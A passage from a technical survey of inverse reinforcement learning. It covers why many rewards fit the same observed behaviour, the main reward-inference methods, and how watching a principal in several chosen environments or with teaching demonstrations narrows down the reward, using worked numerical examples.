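Any other discount factor gives the same two conditions. The two rejected actions in each of the three states give six inequalities, but the same two comparisons recur in every state. The policy shows that state 3 is best but does not determine how states 1 and 2 compare, since no inequality contains both R₁ and R₂. Rewards of (0.4, 0, 1), (0.9, 0.9, 1) and (−50, 0.4, 1) all fit, and more observations of the same policy will not rule any of them out.

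### Constants, units and the limits of one environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that would remain in any environment from the ambiguity that comes from observing only one. Constant rewards such as (7,7,7), like zero weights, fit every policy. An indifferent principal may happen to go to state 3 every time, and a learner that must recognise this indifference would misjudge a principal who goes there because they want to. Amin and Singh therefore do not require the learner to identify constant rewards correctly.

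Adding a constant c to the reward of every state also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the value of every policy rises by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Amin and Singh prove that, for rewards on states, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are the only changes that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. The learner can therefore shift and rescale any non-constant reward so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1, without changing which policies are optimal.

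The rewards (0, 0.4, 1) already have this form. Any ambiguity that remains after standardising comes from the environment and the policy, and some policies leave much less than others. Here are three policies in the same three-state environment.

| Observed policy | Condition on the rewards | Standardised rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to state 3 | R₃ ≥ R₁ and R₃ ≥ R₂ | (0, r, 1) or (r, 0, 1), for any r from 0 to 1 |
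| Stay in state 1 if already there, otherwise go to state 3 | R₁ = R₃ ≥ R₂ | (1, 0, 1) |
| Go round in a circle, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 1 | R₁ = R₂ = R₃ | None, since only constant rewards fit |

The policy in the second row reveals a tie between states 1 and 3, which determines the reward once constant rewards are excluded. The principal in the third row, who circles through the three states, must be indifferent among them, because each state must be at least as valuable as the other two.

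These rows are examples of the three kinds of problem in Komanduru and Honorio's *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They describe the circling kind as having no non-zero reward that fits, although "no non-constant reward" would be more accurate. They are mainly concerned with a learner who has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. When the fit depends on a tie, even a tiny error in the estimates can make the inequalities contradict each other or admit rewards that don't actually fit, and no finite amount of data removes this risk. When some reward makes the policy strictly optimal by a margin β, a sample size proportional to n² log(nk)/β² is enough, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. So a policy narrows down the reward most when the fit depends on a tie, which is also when the learner needs to know the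 transition probabilities exactly.

### Potential shaping

If rewards can depend on the whole transition, from state s through action a to the next state s′, there is much more room for ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the following change preserves the optimal policies. Choose any number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

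R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The proof adds up the extra rewards along any run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀)

The γh(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γh(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only −h(s₀) and γ^T h(s_T) remain, and the second shrinks to zero as T grows. The total reward of every run from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −h(s₀), whichever policy is followed, so the best policies stay best.

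For example, let state 2 have potential 10 and the other states potential 0, with γ = 1/2. Every move into state 2 earns a bonus of 5, and every step that begins there loses 10. The loss comes one step after the bonus, so it counts half as much and the two cancel. If a run can end, the final state must have potential zero, as Skalse and colleagues specify. Otherwise the last term would not cancel and might depend on the policy. A constant potential adds the same amount to every reward, so adding a constant is a special case of shaping.

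Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that shaping and positive rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. In a known environment, many more rewards fit. Skalse and colleagues give the exact set for a principal whose optimal actions are all visible. The learner can choose any value for each state and any positive loss for each suboptimal action, and some reward will produce them. With rewards on states and actions, the three-state example has nine unknown rewards. Three degrees of freedom are the state values, which correspond to shaping. The other six are the losses from the suboptimal actions, and the learner knows only that these are positive.

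Restricting the reward to given features often removes the freedom to shape it. In the three-state example, a reward on states alone cannot depend on where the principal goes next, so γh(s′) must be the same for all three next states. The potential is therefore constant and can only add the same constant to every reward. If the learner also has no feature for state 1, R₁ is fixed at zero, so the added constant must be zero.

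In general, shaping remains possible only if, for some potential h, a weighted sum of the features equals the average of γh(s′) − h(s) for every state and action. A potential has only n values to satisfy nk equations, so a handful of features chosen for other reasons will rarely allow it. One exception is a feature that measures progress toward a goal, defined as γ times the closeness to the goal after each step minus the closeness before it. Its weight can take any value without affecting the optimal policies.

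Removing shaping still doesn't determine how the rewards of states 1 and 2 compare. With R₁ fixed at zero, R₂ can be any number up to R₃, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing one reward.

### The largest margin and the fewest rewards

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. For each state, take the smallest left-hand side among the theorem's inequalities for the rejected actions. This is the lead of the chosen action over its closest rival. The learner maximises

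(sum of the leads over all states) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)

subject to the theorem's inequalities and an upper limit on the size of each reward. The penalty λ favours sparse rewards, in which most states have a reward of zero. All of this fits into a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

In the three-state example, the lead is R₃ minus the larger of R₁ and R₂, and it is the same in every state. Rewards are limited to between −1 and 1. Raising R₃ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the sum of the leads and λ to the penalty. Lowering both R₁ and R₂ from 0 to −1 also adds 3 to the sum, but it adds 2λ to the penalty. The learner therefore returns (−1,−1,1) when λ is below 1.5 and (0,0,1) when it is between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, either change would add more to the penalty than to the sum of the leads, so the learner returns (0,0,0).

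No value of λ leads to (0, 0.4, 1). Both non-zero answers treat states 1 and 2 as equally good. This equality follows from the preference for large leads and few rewards and has no basis in the principal's behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio likewise say that Ng and Russell chose the two criteria to obtain a unique solution.

Amin and Singh tested how accurately this rule recovers the true reward in mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes with ten different penalties, each time showing the learner the whole optimal policy for a single maze. Even with the best combination, the average error in the worst-estimated square was above 5. The test favoured the rule, because the true reward was very sparse, as the penalty assumes.

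### Matching the principal's features

Abbeel and Ng needed only a policy about as good as the principal's, so they dropped the requirement that the learner see the principal's whole policy. The learner watches a number of runs by the principal, who need not be optimal. It averages the discounted feature totals from these runs to estimate the principal's feature expectations, μ_E, and then looks for a policy with nearly the same feature expectations.

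Their simpler algorithm works by projection. It starts with an arbitrary policy and sets the weights to point from that policy's feature expectations towards μ_E. It then finds the best policy for those weights and projects μ_E onto the line through the two policies' feature expectations. The next weights point from this projection towards μ_E, and the process repeats until the projection is within ε of μ_E. The output is a mixture of the policies found.

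Suppose the algorithm starts with A for the tenant who chooses B from flats A (3,0), B (2,2) and C (0,3). Its first guess at the weights is (2,2) − (3,0) = (−1,2), which implies that the tenant dislikes quiet and makes C the best flat. The point nearest to B on the line from A to C is (1.5,1.5), so the next guess is (2,2) − (1.5,1.5) = (0.5,0.5). These weights make B the best flat, and the distance falls to zero. The algorithm has found the right flat, but its final guess weights both features equally, while the true weights are (4,3).

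If the learner's feature expectations μ′ are within ε of μ_E, the loss under any weights w of length 1 is at most ε:

w·μ_E − w·μ′ = w·(μ_E − μ′) = |w| × |μ_E − μ′| × cos θ ≤ ε

where θ is the angle between w and the difference. No better guarantee is possible without knowing something about w, because the loss equals the whole distance if w points in exactly the direction of the difference.

This guarantee compares the learner with the principal, not with the best possible policy, so a learner who matches a mediocre principal will also be mediocre. A weaker guarantee still holds when the features are imperfect. If the true reward differs from w·φ(s) by at most e in every state, the value of each policy changes by at most e/(1 − γ), and the learner's loss is at most ε + 2e/(1 − γ).

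Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations needed. With k features between 0 and 1, watching 2k log(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² runs is enough to get within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, that is about 12,000 runs. Here ε = 1 is a tenth of the largest possible value, which is 10.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir objected to choosing a single reward because a typical problem contains too little information to justify one. Their learner starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each observed action. They assume that the principal takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally, and α measures how reliably the principal chooses good actions. The learner no longer needs a complete policy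 or a perfect principal, but it needs a prior and a value for α.

As α grows, the principal makes almost no mistakes, and the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the consistent set. In the three-state example, suppose each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After the learner sees the principal always go to state 3, the posterior mean rewards are (0.375, 0.375, 0.75). States 1 and 2 have the same mean, as they did under the largest-margin rule. But the posterior also represents the learner's uncertainty about them, giving a probability of one half that state 2 is better than state 1.

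A learner that has to choose a policy can use these averages directly. For a fixed policy, V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is linear in R, so the policy's average value over the possible rewards equals its value under the average reward. The policy that is optimal for the average reward therefore has the smallest expected loss, as Ramachandran and Amir prove.

They also state that Ng and Russell's rule is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, when the principal is optimal and the learner sees the whole policy. The sparsity penalty fits this reading, because the logarithm of a Laplacian prior is, apart from a constant, a negative multiple of the sum of absolute rewards. The margin fits less well, because the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero and so levels off as the lead grows, whereas Ng and Russell's sum keeps growing.

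In experiments on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir found that their method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's and produced better policies. The comparison favoured a method that allows for mistakes, because the agents they observed were deliberately imperfect. Some had stopped learning a little short of the optimum, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

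### Maximum entropy

Feature matching is also ambiguous, because different distributions over routes can have the same average features. Suppose four routes have feature totals of (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2), and the principal's average is (1,1). The learner could match this average by mixing the first and last routes equally, by mixing the middle two equally, or by taking all four equally often. To remove this ambiguity, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that matches the average. Here it gives each route a probability of one quarter.

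When actions have certain outcomes, the maximum-entropy distribution always has the form

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the path's feature total and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths of equal value are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To find w, the learner maximises the probability of the observed paths. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to w is the observed average of the features minus the average that the model predicts. At the maximum this is zero, so the features match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

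The maximum entropy model and Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model assign different probabilities even when every route is equally good. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, the principal chooses between two roads, one of which later splits in two, making three routes of equal value. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives one half to the road that does not split and one quarter to each of the other two routes, so adding a fork makes the routes beyond it less likely.

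For a principal who never errs and has a clear favourite, maximum entropy does not select a direction for the weights. If the tenant always chooses B, the model should give B a probability of 1, which no finite weights can do. Weights of (4,3) give it 88%, and doubling them gives 98%. Weights of (1,1) give it 58%, and multiplying them by ten gives more than 99.9%. Any weights strictly inside the tenant's wedge fit equally well in the limit as they are scaled up, so selecting among them requires a further rule, such as a penalty on large weights. Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting algorithm that acts much like a sparsity penalty.

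Random outcomes cause a different problem. To keep the calculation manageable, Ziebart and colleagues assume that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and weight each action by the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both average 1, but the second has a weight of (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19 against e ≈ 2.72 for the first. The model therefore predicts that the principal will gamble 61% of the time, only because the gamble might turn out well. A version from 2010, maximum causal entropy, uses the expected value of each action instead and gives both a probability of 50%. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

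Ziebart and colleagues tried the original method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose vehicles recorded over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each route. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. Choosing the route with the highest total reward under weights from the action-by-action model gave 77.7%. Two different assumptions about how drivers choose predicted routes almost equally well, so this accuracy is weak evidence that either set of weights is right.

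### The same environment and a new one

Both ways of doing well in the original environment depend on its transition probabilities. If a reward makes the observed policy strictly optimal there, a planner using that reward will recover the policy, even if the reward is wrong. Feature matching limits the loss to ε because μ_E and μ′ come from the same environment. If the transition probabilities change, the principal's feature expectations usually change too. The learner has not seen the new ones, so it has nothing to match and must plan with a reward that it selected for other reasons.

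How much it matters that many rewards fit the same behaviour depends on how the learned reward will be used. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16–24%. They call it the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. These methods suit route planning because most new trips resemble trips that other people have already made. Economists face a harder task when they forecast behaviour under new rules. In Denmark, for example, the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world, so past behaviour contains little direct evidence of the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust list this multiplicity of rewards among the basic challenges that economics and machine learning both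 face.

In the three-state example, the weights selected can depend on an arbitrary first policy. Suppose the learner uses Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm with one feature for each state, and every run starts in state 1. The first guess at the weights is (−1,0,1) if the first policy is always to go to state 1, and (0,−1,1) if it is always to go to state 2. Under both guesses, the best policy is to go to state 3, which matches the principal exactly, so the algorithm stops with a loss of zero.

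Suppose state 3 closes. The principal goes to state 2 and collects a discounted total of 0.4. The learner with weights (−1,0,1) also prefers state 2 and collects the same total. The learner with weights (0,−1,1) stays in state 1 and collects nothing. A learner with Ng and Russell's reward of (0,0,1) or Ramachandran and Amir's averages is indifferent between states 1 and 2. If it tosses a coin once to choose where to stay, it collects 0.2 on average.

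## Watching the same principal in several environments, 2016 to 2019

Once state 3 closes, the principal goes to state 2. A learner who sees this knows that R₂ is at least as large as R₁, which it could not have learned by watching the principal while state 3 was open. In 2016, Amin and Singh turned this observation into a method. Their learner chooses a series of environments and watches the same principal in each. The states and their rewards stay the same, and only the transition probabilities change. Each environment adds inequalities, and the consistent set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them.

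### Two kinds of ambiguity

Observing the principal in more environments cannot remove every ambiguity. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them never changes which policies are optimal, and Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability. They call it experimental unidentifiability when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the learner has seen so far. The ranking of states 1 and 2 was ambiguous in this second way until state 3 closed.

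In one of Amin and Singh's illustrations, a principal in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the principal passes through y whenever a shortest path allows it. A second maze shows that y is rewarding. In a third, x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the principal goes to y. If the other squares are worth nothing and the discount factor is 0.8, settling at y after 4 steps beats settling at x after 11 only if y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of x's.

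Amin and Singh's definition of success ignores representational ambiguity. A learner identifies a reward to within ε if its estimate is within ε of the truth in every state, after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The definition does not cover constant rewards, including zero, because however many environments the learner sees, an indifferent principal could behave in all of them exactly like one with rewards of (0, 0.4, 1).

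### Contests and gambles

A learner that can set the transition probabilities freely can make the experimental ambiguity arbitrarily small. Amin and Singh's algorithm uses only two actions and has two stages.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and lets the principal either stay in a state or move to its partner. A principal who stays in s when they could move to s′ shows that R(s) ≥ R(s′), whatever the discount factor. The pairs do not affect each other, so one environment with d states can compare d/2 pairs. The learner pairs the preferred states again in the next environment, and after about log₂ d environments only the best state is left. Pairing the other states in a similar way, and keeping the worse of each pair, finds the worst state.

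In the second stage, the best and worst states become permanent, so that a principal who enters either one never leaves. In every other state s, the principal can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Taking the gamble shows that

αR_min + (1 − α)R_max ≥ R(s)

and staying shows the opposite inequality. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α, so each choice shows whether R(s) is above or below 1 − α. The learner then moves α to the middle of the remaining range and repeats the test. It can do this for all the states at once, with a different α for each.

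In the three-state example, a contest between states 1 and 2 shows that state 2 is better, and one between states 2 and 3 shows that state 3 is better. State 1 is therefore the worst and state 3 the best. The gambles for state 2 are as follows.

| Chance of state 1 | Value of the gamble | Principal's choice | R₂ is now between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
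| 0.625 | 0.375 | Stay | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.5625 | 0.4375 | Gamble | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

The chance of state 1 converges to 0.6, where the gamble is worth as much as state 2. After six gambles, the midpoint of the range is within 0.01 of the true value of 0.4.

In general, the first stage takes a multiple of log d environments and the second takes about log₂(1/ε), so the total is O(log(d/ε)). With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. Economists have long used similar gambles to measure utility, usually by asking people which option they prefer. Amin and Singh's learner uses only the principal's observed choices.

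The speed of binary search depends on error-free choices. If the principal in the table had taken the second gamble by mistake, the learner would have concluded that R₂ was at most 0.25, and no later test would have corrected this. Mistakes also become more likely as the search proceeds, because the gambles tend to get closer in value to staying.

### Mazes on a ten-by-ten grid

Few experimenters can change transition probabilities at will. A psychologist can add walls to a maze but cannot make a single step carry the mouse from one corner to the opposite one. For a learner with a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule based on the volume of the consistent set. For each available environment, the learner computes the smallest reduction in volume that watching the principal there could produce, across all rewards that are still possible. It then picks the environment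 where this smallest reduction is largest.

They prove that if the consistent set starts with a volume of 1, this greedy rule needs at most n ln(1/ε) environments to come within ε of the largest reduction in volume that any strategy can guarantee with n environments. For example, about 46 greedy choices come within 0.01 of the best reduction that any strategy can guarantee with ten.

They tested greedy selection in the same kind of mazes they had used to test Ng and Russell's largest-margin rule, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. After every maze, the learner used a version of the largest-margin rule to choose a reward from the consistent set. Two other learners did the same but picked their mazes at random, one with walls spread evenly and one with some rows and columns much more open than others. To limit computation, they had the greedy learner consider only ten random mazes at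 a time and estimate volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards.

| Choice of mazes | Mazes seen | Average error in the worst square |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came from watching the principal in many mazes, and random mazes were enough for that. But the random methods' average error of 0.97 was only slightly lower than the error of 1 that a learner would get by finding the best square and giving every other square a reward of zero. The greedy learner's error of 0.27 is small enough to distinguish the squares worth 1 from the empty ones.

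The smaller rewards are hard to measure because the principal seldom has a reason to choose them over the large one. The discount factor in these mazes was 0.8, so a principal chooses a square worth 1 over the square worth 10 only if the better square is at least 11 steps further away (0.8¹⁰ is still above a tenth, and 0.8¹¹ is below it). Such choices may be rare in random mazes. Amin and Singh suggest that the random methods stalled because typical mazes from their distributions could provide no more information.

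### Known tasks and unknown preferences

In 2017, Amin and colleagues added a second source of reward. The principal maximises the sum of each task's reward, which the learner knows, and a personal reward, which is unknown to the learner and stays the same across tasks. When someone parks a car, for instance, the task reward is for getting into the space, while the personal reward covers courtesy to other drivers, which is much harder to write down.

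The task reward lets the learner determine the scale of the principal's personal rewards. Suppose a task adds a bonus to state 2 in the three-state example. A principal with personal rewards of (0, 0.4, 1) prefers state 2 to state 3 once the bonus exceeds 0.6, while a principal with (0, 0.8, 2) needs a bonus of more than 1.2. These two principals would behave identically in every environment if there were no bonuses. Once the scale is known, only an added constant remains ambiguous, and the learner can remove it by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero.

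If the learner chooses the tasks, a single environment is enough. In every state, the principal can stay or move to the reference state, which it can never leave. The learner varies the bonus in each state and watches whether the principal stays. In the three-state example, with state 1 as the reference, the principal stays in both state 2 and state 3 with no bonus, so both rewards are at least zero. With a bonus of −0.5 in each, the principal leaves state 2 but stays in state 3, so R₂ is at most 0.5 and R₃ is at least 0.5.

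Each demonstration halves the range for every state at once, so O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough, however many states there are. If personal rewards are between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01. This is even faster than the gambles, because the learner doesn't have to find the best and worst states first. But it works only if the principal values the task reward exactly as much as the learner assumes. If the principal cares half as much about parking as the learner believes, the learner will overestimate how much the principal cares about courtesy by a factor of two.

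### When someone else sets the tasks

In Amin and colleagues' second setting, the learner does not choose the tasks, just as a household robot usually cannot choose its owner's errands. Tasks arrive in any order, and an adversary may pick them to confuse the learner. For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If that policy is worth over ε less than the principal's own, the principal demonstrates the right one, and this counts as a mistake. Otherwise the principal shows nothing. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes.

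The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the true weights w, and it acts as if the weights were at the centre, c. Suppose it proposes an option with features x, and the principal corrects it to x*. With r as the weights of the known task reward, two things must be true:

(w + r)·(x* − x) > ε

(c + r)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

The first holds because the principal objected, and the second because the learner thought x was at least as good. Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward and leaves

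(w − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The true weights therefore lie on one side of the plane through the centre perpendicular to x* − x, so the learner can discard the half of the ellipsoid on the other side. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

In the unreliable landlord example, a learner whose ellipse is centred on (1, 1) recommends trying for flat B, with features (1, 2.5), but the tenant takes flat A, with features (3, 0). Subtracting B's features from A's gives (2, −2.5), so the learner keeps only the weights that satisfy 2(w₁ − 1) − 2.5(w₂ − 1) ≥ 0. The true weights, (4, 3), are kept because they give 6 − 5 = 1.

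Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is now the number of features. With two features, the ellipse loses at least 15% of its area each time. With ten, the ellipsoid loses at least 4% of its volume. The volume cannot shrink forever, because the cuts never remove weights very close to the true ones. If every weight is between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of an option's features add up to at most 1, any weights that a cut removes differ from the true ones by more than ε/2 in some feature. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible final volume gives

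number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For ε = 0.1, this allows at most 48 mistakes with two features and a little over 1,000 with ten. The number of tasks does not appear in the bound, and nor does the number of options in each task, which matters because an MDP can have trillions of policies.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than a constant times d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary draws the weights at random, and each question offers a choice between nothing and one unit of a single feature. It sets the task reward so that, given everything the learner knows, the two answers are equally likely. Each answer only halves the range for one weight. There are d weights, and each range can halve about log₂(1/ε) times, so the adversary can ask roughly d log₂(1/ε) questions, and the learner gets about half of them wrong. When the learner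 chose the tasks, one demonstration gave the answer to a question about every state, so the number of states did not matter. The adversary can prevent this by asking its questions separately.

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of roughly d. Later work mostly bounds the total loss instead of the number of mistakes.

The proof assumes that a correction reveals the expected features of the principal's whole policy. If the principal shows only sample runs, the bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε², because the learner must average many runs before it can safely make a cut. Amin and colleagues also have the principal start each run in the state where the learner went wrong, because an optimal run from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

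### Few mistakes do not mean known weights

An ellipsoid can lose most of its volume by becoming thin in the directions that the tasks test while staying long in the others. For example, if the same task arrives every day, the learner makes at most one mistake and learns almost nothing else about the weights. So a year without complaints may mean that the learner has found the weights, or only that the tasks were all alike.

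Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If no task could lead the learner into another mistake, however it broke ties, every weight at the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of its true value. But a learner who does not choose the tasks cannot ensure that they reveal its remaining mistakes.

They also consider a learner who must work in one fixed environment but can choose the task rewards. The learner sets the task weights to r = −c, cancelling its current estimate c of the hidden weights w. If the estimate is right, the principal is indifferent among all the options. Otherwise, the principal values each option x at (w − c)·x, so any preference it shows is evidence of the error w − c.

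This works only if the options differ enough for the error to show. Amin and colleagues measure the differences with a number they call the spread. For any direction v of length 1, work out v·x for every option and add up the squared differences from the average. The spread is the square root of this sum in the direction where it is smallest. (In matrix terms, it is the smallest singular value of the feature matrix after subtracting the average option from each column.) If the spread is positive, O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks can reduce the error in every weight to at most

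ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

where K is the number of options. If the spread is zero, all the options have the same value in some direction, and the weights in that direction stay unknown.

The three flats differ widely in their balance of quiet and light: the first score minus the second is 3 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. But their total scores, 3, 4 and 3, are almost the same. After dividing the scores by 4 to meet the theorem's assumptions, the spread is 0.14 and the error is at most 6.9ε. The overall level of the weights is the hardest part to determine, because the tenant has to rent one of the flats and so cannot show how much any flat is worth compared with none. If the tenant may also rent nothing, with features (0,0), the spread rises to 0.53 and the error bound falls to 2.3ε.

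When r = −c, the learner's estimate gives every option a value of zero, so the learner has no reason to recommend one over another. The theorem's proof assumes that it happens to recommend the worst option, which guarantees an objection if the estimate is far enough off. A real learner does not know which option is worst, although it could try them all in turn if there are not too many.

### What a helpful teacher should show

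So far, the principal has acted optimally whether or not this helped the learner. A principal who wants the learner to understand can instead choose what to demonstrate. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer can choose the best training data.

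Their main example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the exit and the top middle cell is grey, while the others are white. The reward depends only on a cell's colour, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the top right cell, the optimal route goes down and around the grey cell, although the way through it is two steps shorter. This route is at least as good when

w_white(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ≥ w_grey

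The bracket equals 2.539. White cells have a negative reward, since otherwise the principal would not hurry to the exit. Grey cells must therefore be at least 2.539 times as bad as white ones. These two conditions imply all the other conditions for the whole policy, and one demonstration from the top right cell establishes both.

A demonstration from the bottom middle cell is much less useful. Both routes from that cell to the exit take two steps, so avoiding the grey cell shows only that grey is no better than white. The possible weights fill a 45-degree wedge, compared with about 21 degrees after the better demonstration.

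Brown and Niekum's algorithm searches for demonstrations like the first one. It uses Ng and Russell's condition to list the half-spaces that bound the consistent set of the optimal policy, then removes the redundant ones with linear programming. Next, it finds which of the remaining half-spaces each possible demonstration would establish, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most new ones. This makes teaching a set cover problem, where the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible.

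An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, from 2012, chose demonstrations that reduced the volume of the consistent set. This method can stop too early. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities combine into an equation and the consistent set becomes flat. Its volume is then zero, even if most of the weights are still unknown. Amin and Singh's greedy rule also measures volume, so ties can cause the same problem there. On 20 random grids with eight features, the volume method picked an average of 8.5 demonstrated actions, and the resulting policies chose the wrong action in 19% of states. Brown and Niekum's method picked an average of 17.2, and its policies were wrong in 0.7% of states. It took about a second, while the volume method took almost three hours.

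Brown and Niekum state that their greedy method is within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the optimum. That is the standard guarantee for the number of half-spaces that a fixed number of greedy choices will cover. The usual guarantee for the number of demonstrations needed to cover every half-space is weaker, and it worsens with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces.

A learner who knows that the principal is teaching can draw conclusions from what the principal leaves out. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, the learner sees one short run along a row of white, orange and black cells. Many rewards make this run optimal. But if black were better than orange, a good teacher would have shown a longer run that made this clear, so the learner infers that the two are equally good. In a simulated ball-sorting task, a learner who reasoned this way needed fewer demonstrations than one who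 did not. The inference is justified only if the principal is trying to teach, because a principal who is not might have stopped there for any reason.

All this teaches the learner the policy without determining the weights. In the six-cell grid, a principal for whom grey is three times as bad as white acts exactly like one for whom it is 300 times as bad. Even perfect teaching stops at the ratio of 2.539, because narrowing the weights further would not change the policy in that grid. In a larger grid where the way around took 20 extra steps, the two principals would behave differently, and the learner would not know which one to follow.

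### Choosing environments, 2022 to 2026

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend the covering method to this problem. Their teacher first picks a small set of environments that together make all the relevant half-spaces available, then picks the feedback to give in each. They prove that one environment may not be enough, even with unlimited feedback. If a second environment allows a difference in feature totals that no combination of differences from the first can produce, some wrong weights will fit everything the principal could show in the first environment but fail in the second.

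In their tests, the teacher chose from 40 layouts and the learner then had to act in ten new ones. The learner did as well as the principal in simple grids and almost as well in grids with lava. It did worse when feedback from the same number of queries was spread at random over the layouts. The teacher had a considerable advantage, though, because it knew the true weights and could list every half-space in advance.

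A learner without a teacher has to choose environments while the weights are still unknown. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) chooses them by expected loss instead of volume. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss, then watches the principal in the environment where that loss is largest. This avoids using demonstrations to resolve ambiguities that would never affect a decision. If the expected loss is zero in every available environment, optimizing the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them.

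An experiment illustrates the rule in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner can move the obstacles. In a fixed maze, the principal only visits the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. When the learner chose the obstacles, it located all three goals and the lava after two runs in each of three mazes. Three random mazes were not enough, partly because some had no route to a goal.

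The advantage over random choice was less consistent in simulated control tasks. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the principal's own behaviour gets 100. In new versions of a continuous maze, learners who chose their environments scored 71, compared with 53 for random choice. In new versions of a swimming task, they scored 69, compared with 53, but copying the principal's actions scored 130. Random choice did slightly better with a hopping robot (56 to 52) and a running robot (40 to 35), although these differences are within the margin of error.

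*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when the choice matters. The principal makes soft-optimal choices, which are random but favour better actions. The learner first watches the principal in each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the least certain weights. The researchers trained learners on sets of ten random environments and measured the largest loss over 1,000 new ones.

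| Choice of environments | All ten about equally different | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| One environment only | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Most informative, after a first phase in turn | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Most informative from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

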